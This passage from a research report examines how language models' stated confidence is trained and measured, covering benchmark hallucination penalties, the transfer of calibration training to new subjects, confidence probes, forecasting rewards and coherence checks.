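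The size of this effect depends on the model. For Gemini 4 Carbon, which makes few errors, guessing instead of abstaining raises the index whenever the chance of being right is above about 58%. For Fable 5.1, guessing lowers the index even if the guess is certain to be right. If the index used the net score instead, guessing would raise it for every model whenever the chance of being right was above 50%.

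Long tasks need a different kind of penalty, because an agent that drafts a legal memo can't reply "I don't know" to the whole task. Artificial Analysis uses one in Harvey LAB-AA, a set of 120 legal tasks that is not part of the index. In the latest version, one model lists possible fabrications in the finished documents, such as a claim about the case with no basis in the files, and then re-examines each one sceptically. A task with even one serious fabrication scores 0, however well it meets the rubric. Artificial Analysis adopted this rule after studies by Harvey, a legal AI company, in which experts said hallucinations were a main reason they preferred one thorough response over another.

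The rule greatly lowers the score of an otherwise perfect memo if it contains an invented fact. But a memo that misses a rubric criterion already fails, so a fabrication doesn't lower its main score any further. An agent can also abandon a task it judges impossible, for instance because a necessary document is missing, but this scores 0 even when the agent is right.

### What developers report

OpenAI publishes its own hallucination rates, which can differ greatly from those of Artificial Analysis. Fortune's *OpenAI quietly boosts some of Astra's evaluation metrics* (2026) compared archived copies of the post that announced GPT-6 Astra. The early copies listed a hallucination rate of 4.2% for Astra, and a copy from later the same day listed 2%. The figure for GPT-5.6 Sol fell from 12.2% to 9.4%. OpenAI said it had made fixes so that the numbers were its best estimate of the available models'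 performance.

The changes made the improvement look larger, since Astra's rate went from about a third of Sol's to about a fifth. Still, both OpenAI and Artificial Analysis found that Astra hallucinates much less than Sol. Their rates aren't comparable with each other. The 51% from Artificial Analysis is a share of only the difficult questions that Astra failed to answer correctly, so it is a poor guide to how often an ordinary reply contains an error.

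The scores don't show whether a calibration reward caused Astra's improvement or whether a correctness-only reward caused Fable 5.1's guessing. Developers publish few details of how they train their leading models, and two successive models can differ in size, training text and instructions as well as in rewards. Size alone can raise the net score. Artificial Analysis finds that larger open models tend to be more accurate on this test, and it attributes most of Fable 5's 7-point lead in June 2026 to accuracy.

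Some of the scores reflect more than one model, because Artificial Analysis tested Fable 5 and Fable 5.1 with a fallback that sends requests flagged as unsafe to another Claude model. Fable 5 used the fallback in about 8% of tasks across the index, mostly on scientific questions, including some from AA-Omniscience. To isolate the effect of a reward, a developer would have to train the same model twice, changing only the reward, as researchers have done with much smaller models.

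## Transfer tests: does calibration carry over to new subjects?

Developers can score a stated probability only on questions with an answer key, but users also ask questions without one. To find out whether training on scored questions helps with the others, researchers have trained models on one subject and tested them on different subjects, using questions with known answers so the results are easy to score. After training, models were nearly always less overconfident on new subjects, and most were also better at separating right answers from wrong ones. But their average confidence was often far from their accuracy, and they may be unable to spot mistakes they make consistently.

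### From HotpotQA to six other tests

Damani and colleagues used six other sets of questions to test the RLCR model that had learned to state its confidence on HotpotQA. TriviaQA and the much harder SimpleQA test factual knowledge, GSM8K and MATH-500 test maths, CommonsenseQA tests everyday knowledge, and GPQA tests graduate-level science. The table shows averages over the six.

| Method | Accuracy | ECE | AUROC | Brier score |
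|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 53.3% | 0.40 | 0.54 | 0.41 |
| Correctness-only reward | 53.9% | 0.46 | 0.50 | 0.46 |
| Correctness-only plus classifier | 53.9% | 0.24 | 0.58 | 0.27 |
| RLCR | 56.2% | 0.21 | 0.68 | 0.21 |

On new subjects, the correctness-only reward made calibration worse, while RLCR roughly halved ECE relative to the untrained model. Results were similar for two other models. Compared with the correctness-only reward, RLCR cut average ECE from 0.48 to 0.20 for OLMo-2-7B and from 0.29 to 0.17 for Qwen3-8B.

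Almost all of the fall in ECE could come from the model no longer stating nearly 100% confidence, without any judgment of individual answers. The RLCR model was 62% accurate on HotpotQA, and if it had stated 62% confidence for every answer, its average ECE on the six tests would have been 0.24. The AUROC of 0.68 is better evidence of transfer, and the Brier score is also better than the 0.25 that a constant 62% would get.

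The results for each test show what didn't transfer.

| Test | RLCR accuracy | Correctness-only ECE | RLCR ECE | RLCR AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SimpleQA | 12.1% | 0.88 | 0.34 | 0.60 |
| GPQA | 41.5% | 0.60 | 0.16 | 0.55 |
| MATH-500 | 45.4% | 0.61 | 0.19 | 0.72 |
| TriviaQA | 60.8% | 0.38 | 0.06 | 0.73 |
| GSM8K | 86.3% | 0.20 | 0.20 | 0.74 |
| CommonsenseQA | 91.3% | 0.09 | 0.30 | 0.73 |

RLCR was best calibrated on TriviaQA, where its accuracy was close to its accuracy on HotpotQA, and worst on the hardest test, SimpleQA, and the easiest, CommonsenseQA. If it was consistently overconfident on SimpleQA and consistently underconfident on CommonsenseQA, its average confidence would have been about 46% and 61% respectively. That would mean its confidence differed by only 15 percentage points between the two tests while its accuracy differed by 79, so the model adjusted to the difficulty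 of the new questions, but not nearly enough.

The correctness-only model appears better calibrated than RLCR on CommonsenseQA, but only by coincidence, as Damani and colleagues point out. Its stated confidence is 85–100% on every dataset, and its accuracy on this one is about 91%. Its confidence separates right answers from wrong ones no better than chance (AUROC 0.50), whereas RLCR's AUROC is 0.73.

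One SimpleQA question asks who won the Oceanography Society's Jerlov Award in 2018. Both models invented an answer. The correctness-only model named Laurence C. Smith with 100% confidence. The RLCR model named a "Dr. David W. Schiedek" with 25% confidence and noted that he wasn't well known in oceanography. Even 25% is too high for a made-up name, but it would at least prompt a reader to check.

Damani and colleagues suggest three reasons why RLCR transfers better than a separate classifier: the model analyzes its doubts in writing, its confidence has to adjust as its answers improve during training, and the same network produces both the answer and the confidence. They tested only the first. Without the written analysis, the average ECE on the six tests rose from 0.21 to 0.26, so the analysis helped, but most of the improvement remained.

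Another of their experiments is relevant to the other two reasons. They took the finished correctness-only model and trained only its analysis and confidence. Its ECE on new subjects was 0.25, not much worse than RLCR's, but its AUROC was only 0.57. Training answers and confidence together may therefore help discrimination transfer. But the correctness-only model may simply have been a poor starting point, which could also explain the low AUROC.

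### From maths to facts

Maths is a popular training subject because a program can mark the answers. Solving a maths problem is very different from recalling an obscure fact, so maths-trained models provide a harder test of transfer.

Damani and colleagues tested their maths-trained models on five other datasets. RLCR had an average ECE of 0.25 and an AUROC of 0.60, compared with 0.49 and 0.52 for the correctness-only reward. The version of RLCR that first imitated 500 written analyses did better on both measures, with an ECE of 0.18 and an AUROC of 0.66. But its accuracy was 43.8%, compared with 50.9% for RLCR without this step.

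At first they suspected that the model had forgotten some of its knowledge. When they read its responses, they found that it often reached the right answer in its reasoning and then wrote an unrelated number in the answer field. Adding one line to the prompt telling it not to put arbitrary numbers there raised accuracy to 49.8%.

The same line made calibration slightly worse, with an ECE of 0.21 and an AUROC of 0.62. A random number given in answer to a history question may be easy to doubt, so part of the warm-up's apparent advantage in calibration may have come from these broken answers.

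Two other groups trained on maths and tested on facts. Wu, Liu and colleagues trained Qwen3-4B with the combined Brier reward. *CALIBER* (Finlay, Kurien and colleagues, 2026) trained models with 7 and 30 billion parameters to state their confidence before reasoning and again after answering. The early confidence estimates how likely the model is to solve the question, and the reward compares it with the share of the model's sampled responses to that question that are right. The late confidence estimates how likely the particular answer is to be right, and the reward compares it with whether that answer is right. The tests used the late confidence.

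All three teams tested on SimpleQA. "Before" means before calibration training. Wu, Liu and colleagues used a smoothed version of ECE that doesn't sort answers into bins.

| Study | Model and method | Accuracy | ECE before | ECE after | AUROC before | AUROC after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Damani and colleagues | 7B, RLCR | 12.0% | 0.81 | 0.54 | 0.50 | 0.52 |
| Damani and colleagues | 7B, RLCR with warm-up | 11.4% | 0.81 | 0.40 | 0.50 | 0.60 |
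| Wu, Liu and colleagues | 4B, combined Brier | 5.8% | 0.82 | 0.46 | 0.56 | 0.70 |
| Finlay and colleagues | 7B, RLCR | 4.9% | 0.72 | 0.55 | 0.59 | 0.66 |
| Finlay and colleagues | 7B, CALIBER | 5.0% | 0.72 | 0.30 | 0.59 | 0.67 |
| Finlay and colleagues | 30B, CALIBER | 4.9% | 0.89 | 0.40 | 0.58 | 0.67 |

Every model improved on both measures, although the gain in AUROC was negligible for RLCR without the warm-up. None was close to calibrated. The model that Wu, Liu and colleagues trained had a Brier score of 0.34. Assigning 0% confidence to every answer would have given a score of 0.06, because 94% of the model's answers were wrong.

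Wu, Liu and colleagues nevertheless conclude that calibration is a skill that can transfer to subjects the model knows little about. They note that their small model's calibration error was similar to that of much larger models, such as Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro (0.45). But the two models differed greatly in accuracy. Gemini 2.5 Pro was right 54.5% of the time, so its error would have been about the same if it had always stated 100% confidence. The small model's error would have been about 0.94 if it had done so, which means it avoided roughly half of the possible overconfidence. Its AUROC of 0.70, against 0.56 for Gemini 2.5 Pro, is stronger support for their conclusion.

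They also tested a second source of confidence, the critic, which is a separate network that their training algorithm uses to predict the reward a response will get. On very hard maths problems, the critic was much better calibrated than the trained model's stated confidence, with a calibration error of 0.06 against 0.18. On SimpleQA it was much worse calibrated, at 0.67 against 0.46, but it was still slightly better at ranking correct answers above incorrect ones (AUROC 0.73 against 0.70).

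### When good calibration at home is misleading

CALIBER did better on tests less extreme than SimpleQA. With CALIBER, the 7-billion-parameter model had an ECE of 0.09 on GPQA and 0.08 on TriviaQA, compared with 0.15 and 0.16 with RLCR. The 30-billion-parameter model reached 0.03 on GPQA, about as good as on maths, though GPQA has only 198 questions. For the smaller model, CALIBER improved only calibration over RLCR, as both methods had an AUROC of about 0.81 on TriviaQA and about 0.6 on GPQA.

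Accuracy on new subjects can also fall. With RLCR, the 30-billion-parameter model scored 42.8% on GPQA, compared with 59.9% with the correctness-only reward and 58.0% with CALIBER.

Finlay and colleagues swapped the targets to check whether it matters which one goes with which confidence. The swap barely changed the smaller model's calibration on maths (its ECE was 0.02 with the swap and 0.03 without), but it raised the model's ECE on SimpleQA from 0.30 to 0.53. Calibration was also worse with the swapped targets on GPQA and TriviaQA, and for both sizes of model. Testing the smaller model only on maths would have missed this difference.

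Another comparison shows that a model can look well calibrated on its training subject but fail on others. CoCA-lite, a simplified version of an earlier method, has the model state its confidence only before it reasons. On maths, the 30-billion-parameter CoCA-lite model had an ECE of 0.02, almost the same as CALIBER's, but its AUROC was 0.51, close to chance.

| Test | Accuracy | CoCA-lite ECE | ECE from always stating 80.5% |
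|---|---|---|---|
| Maths | 82.8% | 0.02 | 0.02 |
| GPQA | 61.4% | 0.19 | 0.19 |
| TriviaQA | 62.1% | 0.18 | 0.18 |
| SimpleQA | 4.9% | 0.76 | 0.76 |

A single constant reproduces the ECE on all four tests. The model had evidently learned roughly how often it was right about maths, and it kept stating that figure when the subject changed. The constant hedge described in earlier sections is therefore worse than its excellent ECE on the training subject suggests. CALIBER's stated confidence, by contrast, varied with the answer. On the three new tests, the smaller model's late confidence was on average 5 points higher than its early confidence when the answer was right, and almost 4 points lower when it was wrong.

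### Reading confidence from inside the model

A model's internal activity may hold information about its reliability that its stated confidence doesn't convey. *Shared Experience, Separate Learning* (Ni, Bi and colleagues, 2026) therefore trains the model only for correctness, as usual, and trains a small separate network, CoCal, alongside it. CoCal reads the model's internal activity during each training response and learns to predict whether the response is right.

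CoCal doesn't change the model, so it can't make the answers worse. Across five maths tests with Qwen3-8B, accuracy was 9.9 points lower with RLCR and 5.0 points lower with DCPO than with CoCal. CoCal's ECE was 0.10 and its AUROC 0.90, slightly better than RLCR's 0.11 and 0.86.

Ni and colleagues then tested the maths-trained network on five sets of factual questions. They report that its advantage grew over RLCR, DCPO and an identical network trained only on the finished model's responses. One possible reason is that CoCal uses the model's failures from every stage of training, including early mistakes that later become rare. However, the advantage is relative, so it could have grown because the other methods deteriorated faster. CoCal also needs access to the model's internals and doesn't improve the confidence that the model itself writes.

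In *Future Confidence Distillation in Large Language Models*, Kale (2026) trained a probe to estimate whether an answer was right from the model's internal activity after answering. Kale then trained a second predictor to estimate the probe's output from the activity before answering. The tests covered factual recall, logic and maths, with three datasets in each. Kale claims that the second predictor transfers between datasets within the same domain, such as two sets of factual questions, which is a much smaller step than from maths to facts.

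### What models learn when they predict their own accuracy

These experiments show how much of the training carries over, but not which signal the model uses. Yax, Palminteri and Oudeyer (2026) tried to identify that signal in *LLMs Learn different forms of metacognition* by training ten open models of roughly 3 to 14 billion parameters to predict how likely they were to answer a question correctly.

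They used multiple-choice questions on academic subjects (MMLU-Pro), medicine (MedMCQA) and arithmetic. The models picked an option without any written reasoning. This makes it possible to calculate two quantities exactly from the probabilities that the model gives the options:

- accuracy on a question, which is the probability on the right option
- output consistency, which is how concentrated the probabilities are on any one option

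The formula for output consistency is

consistency = 1 − H/ln M

where M is the number of options and H is the entropy, −Σ p ln p, of their probabilities p. It is 0 if all options are equally likely and 1 if the model always picks the same one, whether or not that option is right.

Yax and colleagues trained each model to predict its accuracy before answering. They read the prediction from a probe on the model's final internal state, whereas the earlier experiments used stated confidence. They also kept whole topics out of training. For example, a model trained on biology, law and physics had to predict its accuracy on history and philosophy.

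Before training, the models' stated confidence was almost unrelated to their accuracy on the test topics, with an average correlation of 0.04. After training, the probe's predictions had a correlation of 0.73 with accuracy. Some of this large improvement may come from using a probe instead of asking the models for a number.

The table shows what the predictions of one model, Qwen3.5-9B, followed on the test topics.

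| Training and test subject | Correlation with accuracy | Correlation with output consistency |
|---|---|---|
| Medicine | 0.81 | 0.94 |
| Arithmetic | 0.99 | 0.84 |

The model predicted its accuracy almost perfectly on arithmetic. But its prediction on medicine reflected how settled its answer was more than how accurate it was, even though training had rewarded it only for predicting accuracy. The other models mostly showed the same pattern, and results on MMLU-Pro resembled those on medicine.

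This is probably because the test topics differed in how closely they resembled the training questions. The arithmetic test used easy multiplication, and the training included easy addition and harder multiplication. The medical test used ophthalmology, physiology and skin diseases, which were quite different from the training topics. When Yax and colleagues gave the arithmetic-trained models medical and academic questions, the models' predictions also followed consistency more closely than accuracy.

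They then measured how far each of 38,581 individual test questions was from its 100 nearest training questions, using another model to turn each question into a list of numbers that is similar for texts with similar meanings. The farther away a question was, the closer the prediction tended to be to consistency relative to accuracy. The correlation was 0.49, so distance explains about a quarter of the variation. Some of this correlation may reflect the contrast between arithmetic and the other subjects, since arithmetic questions closely resemble one another.

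The order of learning fits this explanation. On medicine and MMLU-Pro, the models first learned to follow consistency. With more training, they learned to predict their accuracy on the training questions almost perfectly, but on the test topics they still followed consistency. They seem to have learned how well they did on particular questions, which helps little with others.

A probe on the final internal state might pick up consistency only because the answer probabilities are calculated from that state. Yax and colleagues repeated the experiment with a probe halfway through the network. Its predictions were less accurate, with an average correlation of 0.55, but still followed consistency. On arithmetic, it largely lost the original probe's ability to follow accuracy more closely than consistency. The effect of distance also largely disappeared (a correlation of 0.07). The link to consistency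 is therefore not just a result of probing the final state, but the finding about distance depends on where the probe is placed.

People may do something similar. Yax and colleagues cite a 2021 experiment by Caziot and Mamassian in which people's confidence in what they had perceived followed their self-consistency more closely than their accuracy. Self-consistency here means the chance of giving the same answer again, which is related but not identical to output consistency.

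### Firmly held wrong answers

Basing confidence on consistency is reasonable, since a model that is accurate on a subject usually repeats an answer because the answer is right. This strategy fails when the model has learned something false. The table shows made-up probabilities for three questions, each with four options.

| Question | Probabilities | Accuracy | Output consistency |
|---|---|---|---|
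| Capital of France | Paris 97%, three others 1% each | 97% | 0.88 |
| Capital of Australia | Sydney 97%, Canberra and two others 1% each | 1% | 0.88 |
| Capital of Kiribati | Tarawa 40%, three others 20% each | 40% | 0.04 |

If the model's confidence tracks how consistent its answers are, it will be appropriately high for France and low for Kiribati. But it will be as high for Australia as for France, even though the model's answer for Australia is almost certainly wrong.

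The medical results contain many cases like this. Qwen3.5-9B kept choosing the same wrong option on many questions, so its accuracy on them was close to zero. It greatly overestimated its accuracy on many of these questions, and it never predicted below 25%, the accuracy of a random guess.

It is less clear whether larger models have the same blind spot. Yax and colleagues tested only fairly small models, at reduced numerical precision, on multiple-choice questions without written reasoning. A model that works through a problem might notice a contradiction that it would miss when answering immediately. For the two newer models that Meyer and colleagues tested on trivia, stated confidence predicted errors better than consistency measured with three extra samples. Those models must therefore have had some information beyond what that measure captured.

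### Do the results conflict?

The encouraging and discouraging results mostly come from measuring different things. A model whose ECE falls from a very high level has become less overconfident, but its confidence may still not match its accuracy on the new subject, and may be no lower on wrong answers than on right ones.

A simple example shows how firmly held errors could produce the observed pattern. A model gives 1,000 answers in each of two subjects, half of them firm and half unsure. During training on the familiar subject, it learned to state 90% confidence for firm answers and 30% for unsure ones. The new subject contains more popular misconceptions.

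| | Familiar subject | New subject |
|---|---|---|
| Firm answers that are right | 450 of 500 | 300 of 500 |
| Unsure answers that are right | 150 of 500 | 150 of 500 |
| ECE | 0 | 0.15 |
| AUROC | 0.81 | 0.65 |
| Wrong answers stated at 90% | 50 of 400 | 200 of 550 |

In the new subject, the model's firm answers are still right more often than its unsure ones, so its AUROC stays well above 0.5. But its 90% confidence in the firm answers is now 30 points too high. The modest AUROCs and large calibration errors in the transfer tests would both fit this account. It remains a hypothesis, because those tests mostly used confidence the model stated after written reasoning, whereas Yax and colleagues took a prediction from a probe before the model answered.

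A large change in accuracy seems to harm calibration more than a change of subject does. TriviaQA and SimpleQA both ask short factual questions on subjects far from maths, yet the smaller CALIBER model had an ECE of 0.08 on TriviaQA and 0.30 on SimpleQA. The main difference between the two is difficulty. The model's accuracy was 78% on the maths test, 63% on TriviaQA and 5% on SimpleQA. The hardest questions are therefore a particular concern, because they are where users most need a warning.

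A developer with an answer key for the new subject can fix part of the problem. In the example, checking a few hundred answers would show that "90%" should be 60%, and replacing the number would bring the ECE back to about 0. The AUROC would stay at 0.65, because the 200 firm answers that are wrong would still have the same confidence as the 300 that are right. Telling them apart requires information beyond the model's consistency, such as a search result or a second source.

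## Questions whose answers cannot be checked

The transfer tests all used questions with known answers, but people also ask models about the next decade's elections, events that left no records, and what is morally right. Researchers have found several substitutes for an answer key on such questions. Some work well as training signals, but none directly measures calibration on questions that remain unresolved.

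### Five kinds of question

A question can lack a usable answer for several reasons, and a good reply depends on which one applies.

| Kind | Example | What a good reply does | Possible training signal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Event still to come | Who will win the 2032 US presidential election? | Gives probabilities that match how often such forecasts come true | The outcome, once it is known |
| Fact nobody can verify | Did Shakespeare ever visit Italy? | Gives a probability that fits the surviving evidence, and says how thin that evidence is | Consistency with the model's other answers |
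| Missing information or false premise | A train leaves at 9:00 and travels 120 km. When does it arrive? | Names the missing speed, and asks for it or gives an answer for each likely speed | The trainer's knowledge of what is missing |
| Expert disagreement | Should a patient with mild symptoms have surgery now or wait? | Sets out the main positions, how much support each has and why they differ | The experts' opinions |
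| Value question | Was a particular war justified? | Separates doubt about facts from differences in values | Ratings by people or models |

Answering "It's uncertain" would be accurate for most of these examples but would help very few of the people asking. The person asking about the train needs a clarifying question, while the person asking about Shakespeare could use a numerical estimate. When a question rests on a false premise, expressing doubt may even be the wrong response. If a user asks why Einstein won the Nobel Prize for relativity, the model should say with confidence that he won it mainly for explaining the photoelectric effect.

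Many real questions involve several kinds of uncertainty. Whether to raise the retirement age, for example, depends on forecasts of life expectancy, on economic effects that experts disagree about, and on what the young owe the old.

### Why the reward can't settle the matter

Suppose two models give identical replies to every question the trainer can score. On all other questions, one states a confidence that fits its evidence and the other always states 99%. The training reward is an average over the scored questions, so both models earn the same reward. This is true of the Brier score, the log score and any other reward that needs an answer key. Adding more scored questions doesn't help unless they include questions on which the models differ. The proofs about honest confidence therefore can't show which of these models training will produce.

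Whether calibration learned on scored questions transfers to unscored ones is an empirical matter that depends on how the network generalizes. Transfer seems most likely when the model can't tell the two kinds of question apart. Suppose the birth record of one obscure eighteenth-century engineer survives and another's burned. If nothing in the model's training text shows which is which, it has to treat questions about their birthdays alike, and a habit of stating low confidence should apply to both. A question about whether a war was justified looks nothing like a trivia question, so a model could easily learn a separate habit for it.

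A model can set its confidence the same way for checkable and uncheckable questions and still state the wrong confidence for the uncheckable ones. An engineer whose birth record survives is probably better documented otherwise, so the model's memory of him may be more reliable. Perhaps its consistent answers are right 80% of the time for engineers with surviving records and 50% of the time for those without. If the model's confidence follows the consistency of its outputs, as Yax and colleagues found for several small models, it would state 80% for both groups, and nobody could detect the error.

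### Waiting for the outcome

Some open questions become checkable when they are posed as forecasts, because a trainer can score the model's stated probability once the outcome is known. Developers usually don't have to wait for the outcome, since they can ask about events that happened after the model's training text ends.

In *Scaling Open-Ended Reasoning To Predict the Future*, Chandak, Goel and colleagues (2025) used language models to turn about 248,000 news articles into 52,183 questions with short answers, such as which country would host the COP30 climate conference. More than 40% of the questions they initially selected contained the answer. Training with these questions included made the model worse at forecasting, so they rewrote or removed them.

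They trained Qwen3-8B with three rewards: correctness only, the combined Brier reward c − (q − c)², and the same combined reward with an extra point for a right answer, 2c − (q − c)².

The model rewarded only for correctness was so overconfident that it would have earned a higher combined Brier score by stating 0% confidence in every answer. The combined Brier reward fixed the overconfidence, but the model then answered "Unknown" with almost no confidence in about 40% of samples. Adding the extra point reduced this to about 4%, and the resulting model was also more accurate, with an equally good Brier score.

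Under the combined Brier reward, a guess with a 5% chance of being right and an honestly stated confidence earns 0.0025 on average, barely more than giving up. An extra point for a correct answer raises that average to 0.0525. Honest confidence is still optimal, because adding the point has the same effect on incentives as halving the weight of the Brier penalty. For forecasts this seems a clear improvement, since a reader learns more from a named candidate at 5% than from "Unknown".

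The final model, OpenForecaster 8B, had a better Brier score than the much larger GPT-OSS-120B on 302 new questions about events between May and August 2025. Its calibration also improved on SimpleQA, GPQA and MMLU-Pro, none of which involve forecasting. This is encouraging evidence that the improvement transfers to other subjects, although all three tests have answer keys.

Other researchers train models to predict yes-or-no events. The question fixes the event in advance, so the model can't raise its reward by deliberately choosing a wrong answer, and the Brier or log score is safe to use on its own. In *Outcome-based Reinforcement Learning to Predict the Future*, Turtel, Franklin and colleagues (2025) used the Brier score to train a 14-billion-parameter model on questions from the prediction market Polymarket and a larger set of generated questions. In *Future-as-Label*, Turtel, Wilczewski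 and colleagues (2026) used the log score to train Qwen3-32B on 5,120 questions generated from news. They tested the model partly on questions from the forecasting site Metaculus.

| Study | Test | ECE before | ECE after | Brier score before | Brier score after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Turtel and colleagues (2025) | 1,265 Polymarket questions | 0.089 | 0.062 | 0.215 | 0.190 |
| Turtel and colleagues (2026) | 293 Metaculus questions | 0.218 | 0.104 | 0.247 | 0.179 |
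| Turtel and colleagues (2026) | 500 generated questions | 0.173 | 0.060 | 0.243 | 0.198 |

The Polymarket result combines seven forecasts for each question. The market's own prices did better, with an ECE of 0.043 and a Brier score of 0.151.

Before training, Qwen3-32B did barely better on Metaculus than always forecasting 50%, which gives a Brier score of 0.25. Part of its improvement may come from learning how rarely the events in such questions happen. If only 23% of the Metaculus events happened, forecasting 23% every time would also score about 0.18. An AUROC would show how much of the gain came from telling likely events from unlikely ones.

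The Polymarket experiments also support the earlier warning about dividing rewards by their standard deviation. With the division, 39.3% of forecasts were below 10% or above 90%, and many were exactly 0% or 100%. Without it, 7.9% were in those ranges.

A few developers train models on questions about future events and wait for the outcomes. *FutureWorld*, a training system by Han, Zhang and colleagues (2026), gives three small models 500 questions every evening about events due to resolve the next day, such as the highest temperature in Dallas. The models search the web and state a probability. The following evening, the system looks up the outcomes, calculates the Brier reward and updates the models. Over eight days, accuracy, Brier score and expected calibration error all generally improved. The answers can't leak because they don't exist yet. However, the models could look up prediction-market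 odds, so they may partly have learned to find and copy other people's forecasts.

Training a model to forecast doesn't guarantee good calibration, even on forecasts. In *What LLM Forecasters Know but Don't Say*, Sarfati, Tiwari and colleagues (2026) tested Eternis-Forecaster 8B, another model trained from Qwen3-8B. It was right 70% of the time when it gave 93% confidence, and 44% of the time when it gave 75%. Its AUROC was 0.76 on questions from the same collection as its training data, but only 0.59 on questions drawn from Al Jazeera news.

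### What forecasting leaves out

Forecasting datasets over-represent questions with clear, early answers. Chandak and colleagues kept 7% of the questions their model drafted. They dropped some for harmless reasons, such as having a better question from the same article, but 60% failed the first check, most often because the article didn't settle the answer clearly. Han and colleagues found no outcome for about 36% of their questions on the evening they looked, and discarded them. Some websites were slow to publish outcomes, but some events had been postponed or cancelled. A model trained on the remaining questions never loses reward for overconfidence about such events.

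The time horizons are also short, ranging from one day in *FutureWorld* to several weeks in *Future-as-Label*. OpenForecaster's accuracy fell gradually over the four months of its test, which suggests that even a few more months make forecasting harder. A forecast about 2050 cannot be scored until 2050, which is too late to train today's models.

Predicting events that resolve soon may also call for a different kind of judgement than answering questions that can't be checked. A forecaster can estimate tomorrow's temperature in Dallas from thousands of similar days, but has no comparable record for the long-run effects of a new technology or for Shakespeare's travels. Good results on near-term events are some evidence that a model weighs information sensibly, but they don't show that its 70% confidence is as well calibrated on uncheckable questions.

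A reader could try to judge an unresolvable forecast by the model's written reasoning instead. Sarfati and colleagues tested how reliable this reasoning is by removing one news article at a time from the prompt. The removal moved Eternis-Forecaster's stated probability by more than 5 percentage points in 460 cases, but in 107 of these (23%) the reasoning didn't change beyond its normal variation. Such omissions were rarer with fake articles that the researchers added. The model relied on one without mentioning it in only 12 of 489 questions. Its reasoning is therefore useful evidence about the forecast, but an incomplete account of what produced it.

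### Betting against the model

A coherence check compares a model's probabilities with each other, so it needs no answer key. Suppose a model gives 70% to "Shakespeare visited Italy" and, in a separate conversation, 50% to "Shakespeare never visited Italy". Exactly one of these is true, so the probabilities should add up to 100%, but they add up to 120%.

A bettor could exploit a model that gives probabilities of 0.70 and 0.50 to two claims when exactly one of them must be true. If the model will pay $0.70 and $0.50 for tickets that each pay $1 when the corresponding claim is true, the bettor can sell it both for $1.20. One ticket must pay $1, so the bettor keeps $0.20 whichever claim is true. A set of bets that guarantees a profit is called a Dutch book. The Italian mathematician Bruno de Finetti proved that a set of probabilities is coherent exactly when no Dutch book against it exists.

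Removing the contradiction is guaranteed to improve the forecasts, but not by much. The nearest coherent pair is 60% and 40%. The table compares the total Brier penalty across both claims for each pair of forecasts, including a second coherent pair that gives the visit a much lower probability.

| Probability that he visited, and that he didn't | Penalty if he visited | Penalty if he didn't |
|---|---|---|
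| 70% and 50% | 0.34 | 0.74 |
| 60% and 40% | 0.32 | 0.72 |
| 2% and 98% | 1.92 | 0.001 |

Moving to 60% and 40% lowers the penalty by 0.02 whether or not Shakespeare ever left England, but if he never did, nearly all of the error remains. The second and third rows are both coherent, so a coherence check can't distinguish between them.

In *Consistency Checks for Language Model Forecasters*, Paleka, Sudhir and colleagues (2024) use ten consistency checks. They score each violation by the profit a bettor could guarantee in a market whose prices adjust as people trade. A forecaster that gives a claim 70% and its negation 50% scores about 0.043, above the 0.01 limit for passing. They also released 3,000 checks on questions that resolve by 2028, and Chandak and colleagues used these checks to test OpenForecaster. Lower scores are better in this table.

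| Check | Rule | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Negation | A and "not A" add up to 100% | 0.043 | 0.063 |
| Paraphrase | Two wordings of A get the same probability | 0.030 | 0.020 |
| Consequence | If A implies B, A is no likelier than B | 0.010 | 0.003 |
| And | "A and B" is no likelier than A or B alone | 0.016 | 0.004 |
| Conditional | P(A) × P(B if A) equals P(A and B) | 0.039 | 0.033 |
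| Average of all ten checks | | 0.031 | 0.026 |

The improvement in consistency is smaller than the headline figures. Chandak and colleagues report a 44% reduction in inconsistency in their main text, but their detailed results show a 15% reduction. On a second measure, the reductions are 19% and 4%, respectively. Consistency on negation, the simplest check, got worse. Before training, the average violation was about as large as giving 70% to an event and 50% to its negation, and afterwards it was about as large as giving them 70% and 54%. Training on outcomes therefore improved the forecasts but did not make them reliably coherent.

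More coherent forecasters tend to be more accurate. Among the 2024 models that Paleka and colleagues tested, those with more consistent forecasts had better Brier scores. The correlation was above 0.9 for some consistency checks, but other checks showed little relation. In *Dutch Books for Language Models*, Andrews and Sarkar (2026) found a rank correlation of 0.91 between coherence and accuracy across 15 models that forecast the next day's stock returns. They measured incoherence as the profit a bettor could guarantee on a total stake of $1, which would be $0.10 in the Shakespeare example. This profit ranged from $0.002 for GPT-OSS-120B to $0.20 for Mistral Small 3.2.

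Andrews and Sarkar also asked about single trading days 2, 5 and 10 years away, which have no outcomes yet. The guaranteed profit was between $0.007 and $0.008, three to four times the figure for the next day. This shows that researchers can measure coherence on unresolved questions, but they don't know whether it still correlates with accuracy there, because they need outcomes to calculate that correlation.

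The best current models give quite coherent probabilities. In *Latent Coherence*, Potash (2026) gave seven models short sets of records and checked whether their probabilities were consistent with one another. For example, a model might judge that a news source is 60% likely to be careful, and that its report is 90% likely to be true if the source is careful and 50% likely if it is not. The model should then say that the report is 0.6 × 90% + 0.4 × 50% = 74% likely to be true. On average, GPT-6.1 Sol's direct answers differed from such sums by 1.5 percentage points, and Claude Opus 5.5's by 1.9.

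Potash knew the correct probabilities because he had generated the records from known rules. On a log-odds scale, the two models' errors were three to four times as large as their inconsistencies, so being coherent didn't make them accurate. But within every model, larger inconsistencies went with larger errors, with rank correlations from 0.40 to 0.62. Some of this correlation is unavoidable, since two conflicting answers can't both be right. A developer could check for inconsistencies to flag doubtful answers on questions without an answer key, though this would miss wrong answers that are consistent with each other.

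### Training for coherence

Rewarding coherence is one possible way to train models on unresolvable questions, and it might help if coherence goes with accuracy. Paleka and colleagues tried a simpler version without training, in which a program asked a model related questions and adjusted its forecasts so that they agreed with each other. The forecasts improved on the checks the program enforced, but not on other checks, and they didn't become more accurate.

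In *Understanding as No-Arbitrage*, Dragonevskiy (2026) trained small models against a simulated bettor and penalized them for any profit the bettor could guarantee. The profit available from contradictions between a claim and its negation fell by a factor of about 100, and the improvement carried over to a more complex logical pattern not used in training. However, half of the runs collapsed into uninformative answers.

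A model that hedges reflexively, giving 50% to every claim and 50% to its negation, can't lose money to a bettor who only exploits inconsistent probabilities. Adding a calibration term to the reward kept the model from collapsing into such answers without lowering its accuracy on the task. But calibration has to be measured against known answers, so the method still needs checkable questions to keep the model informative.

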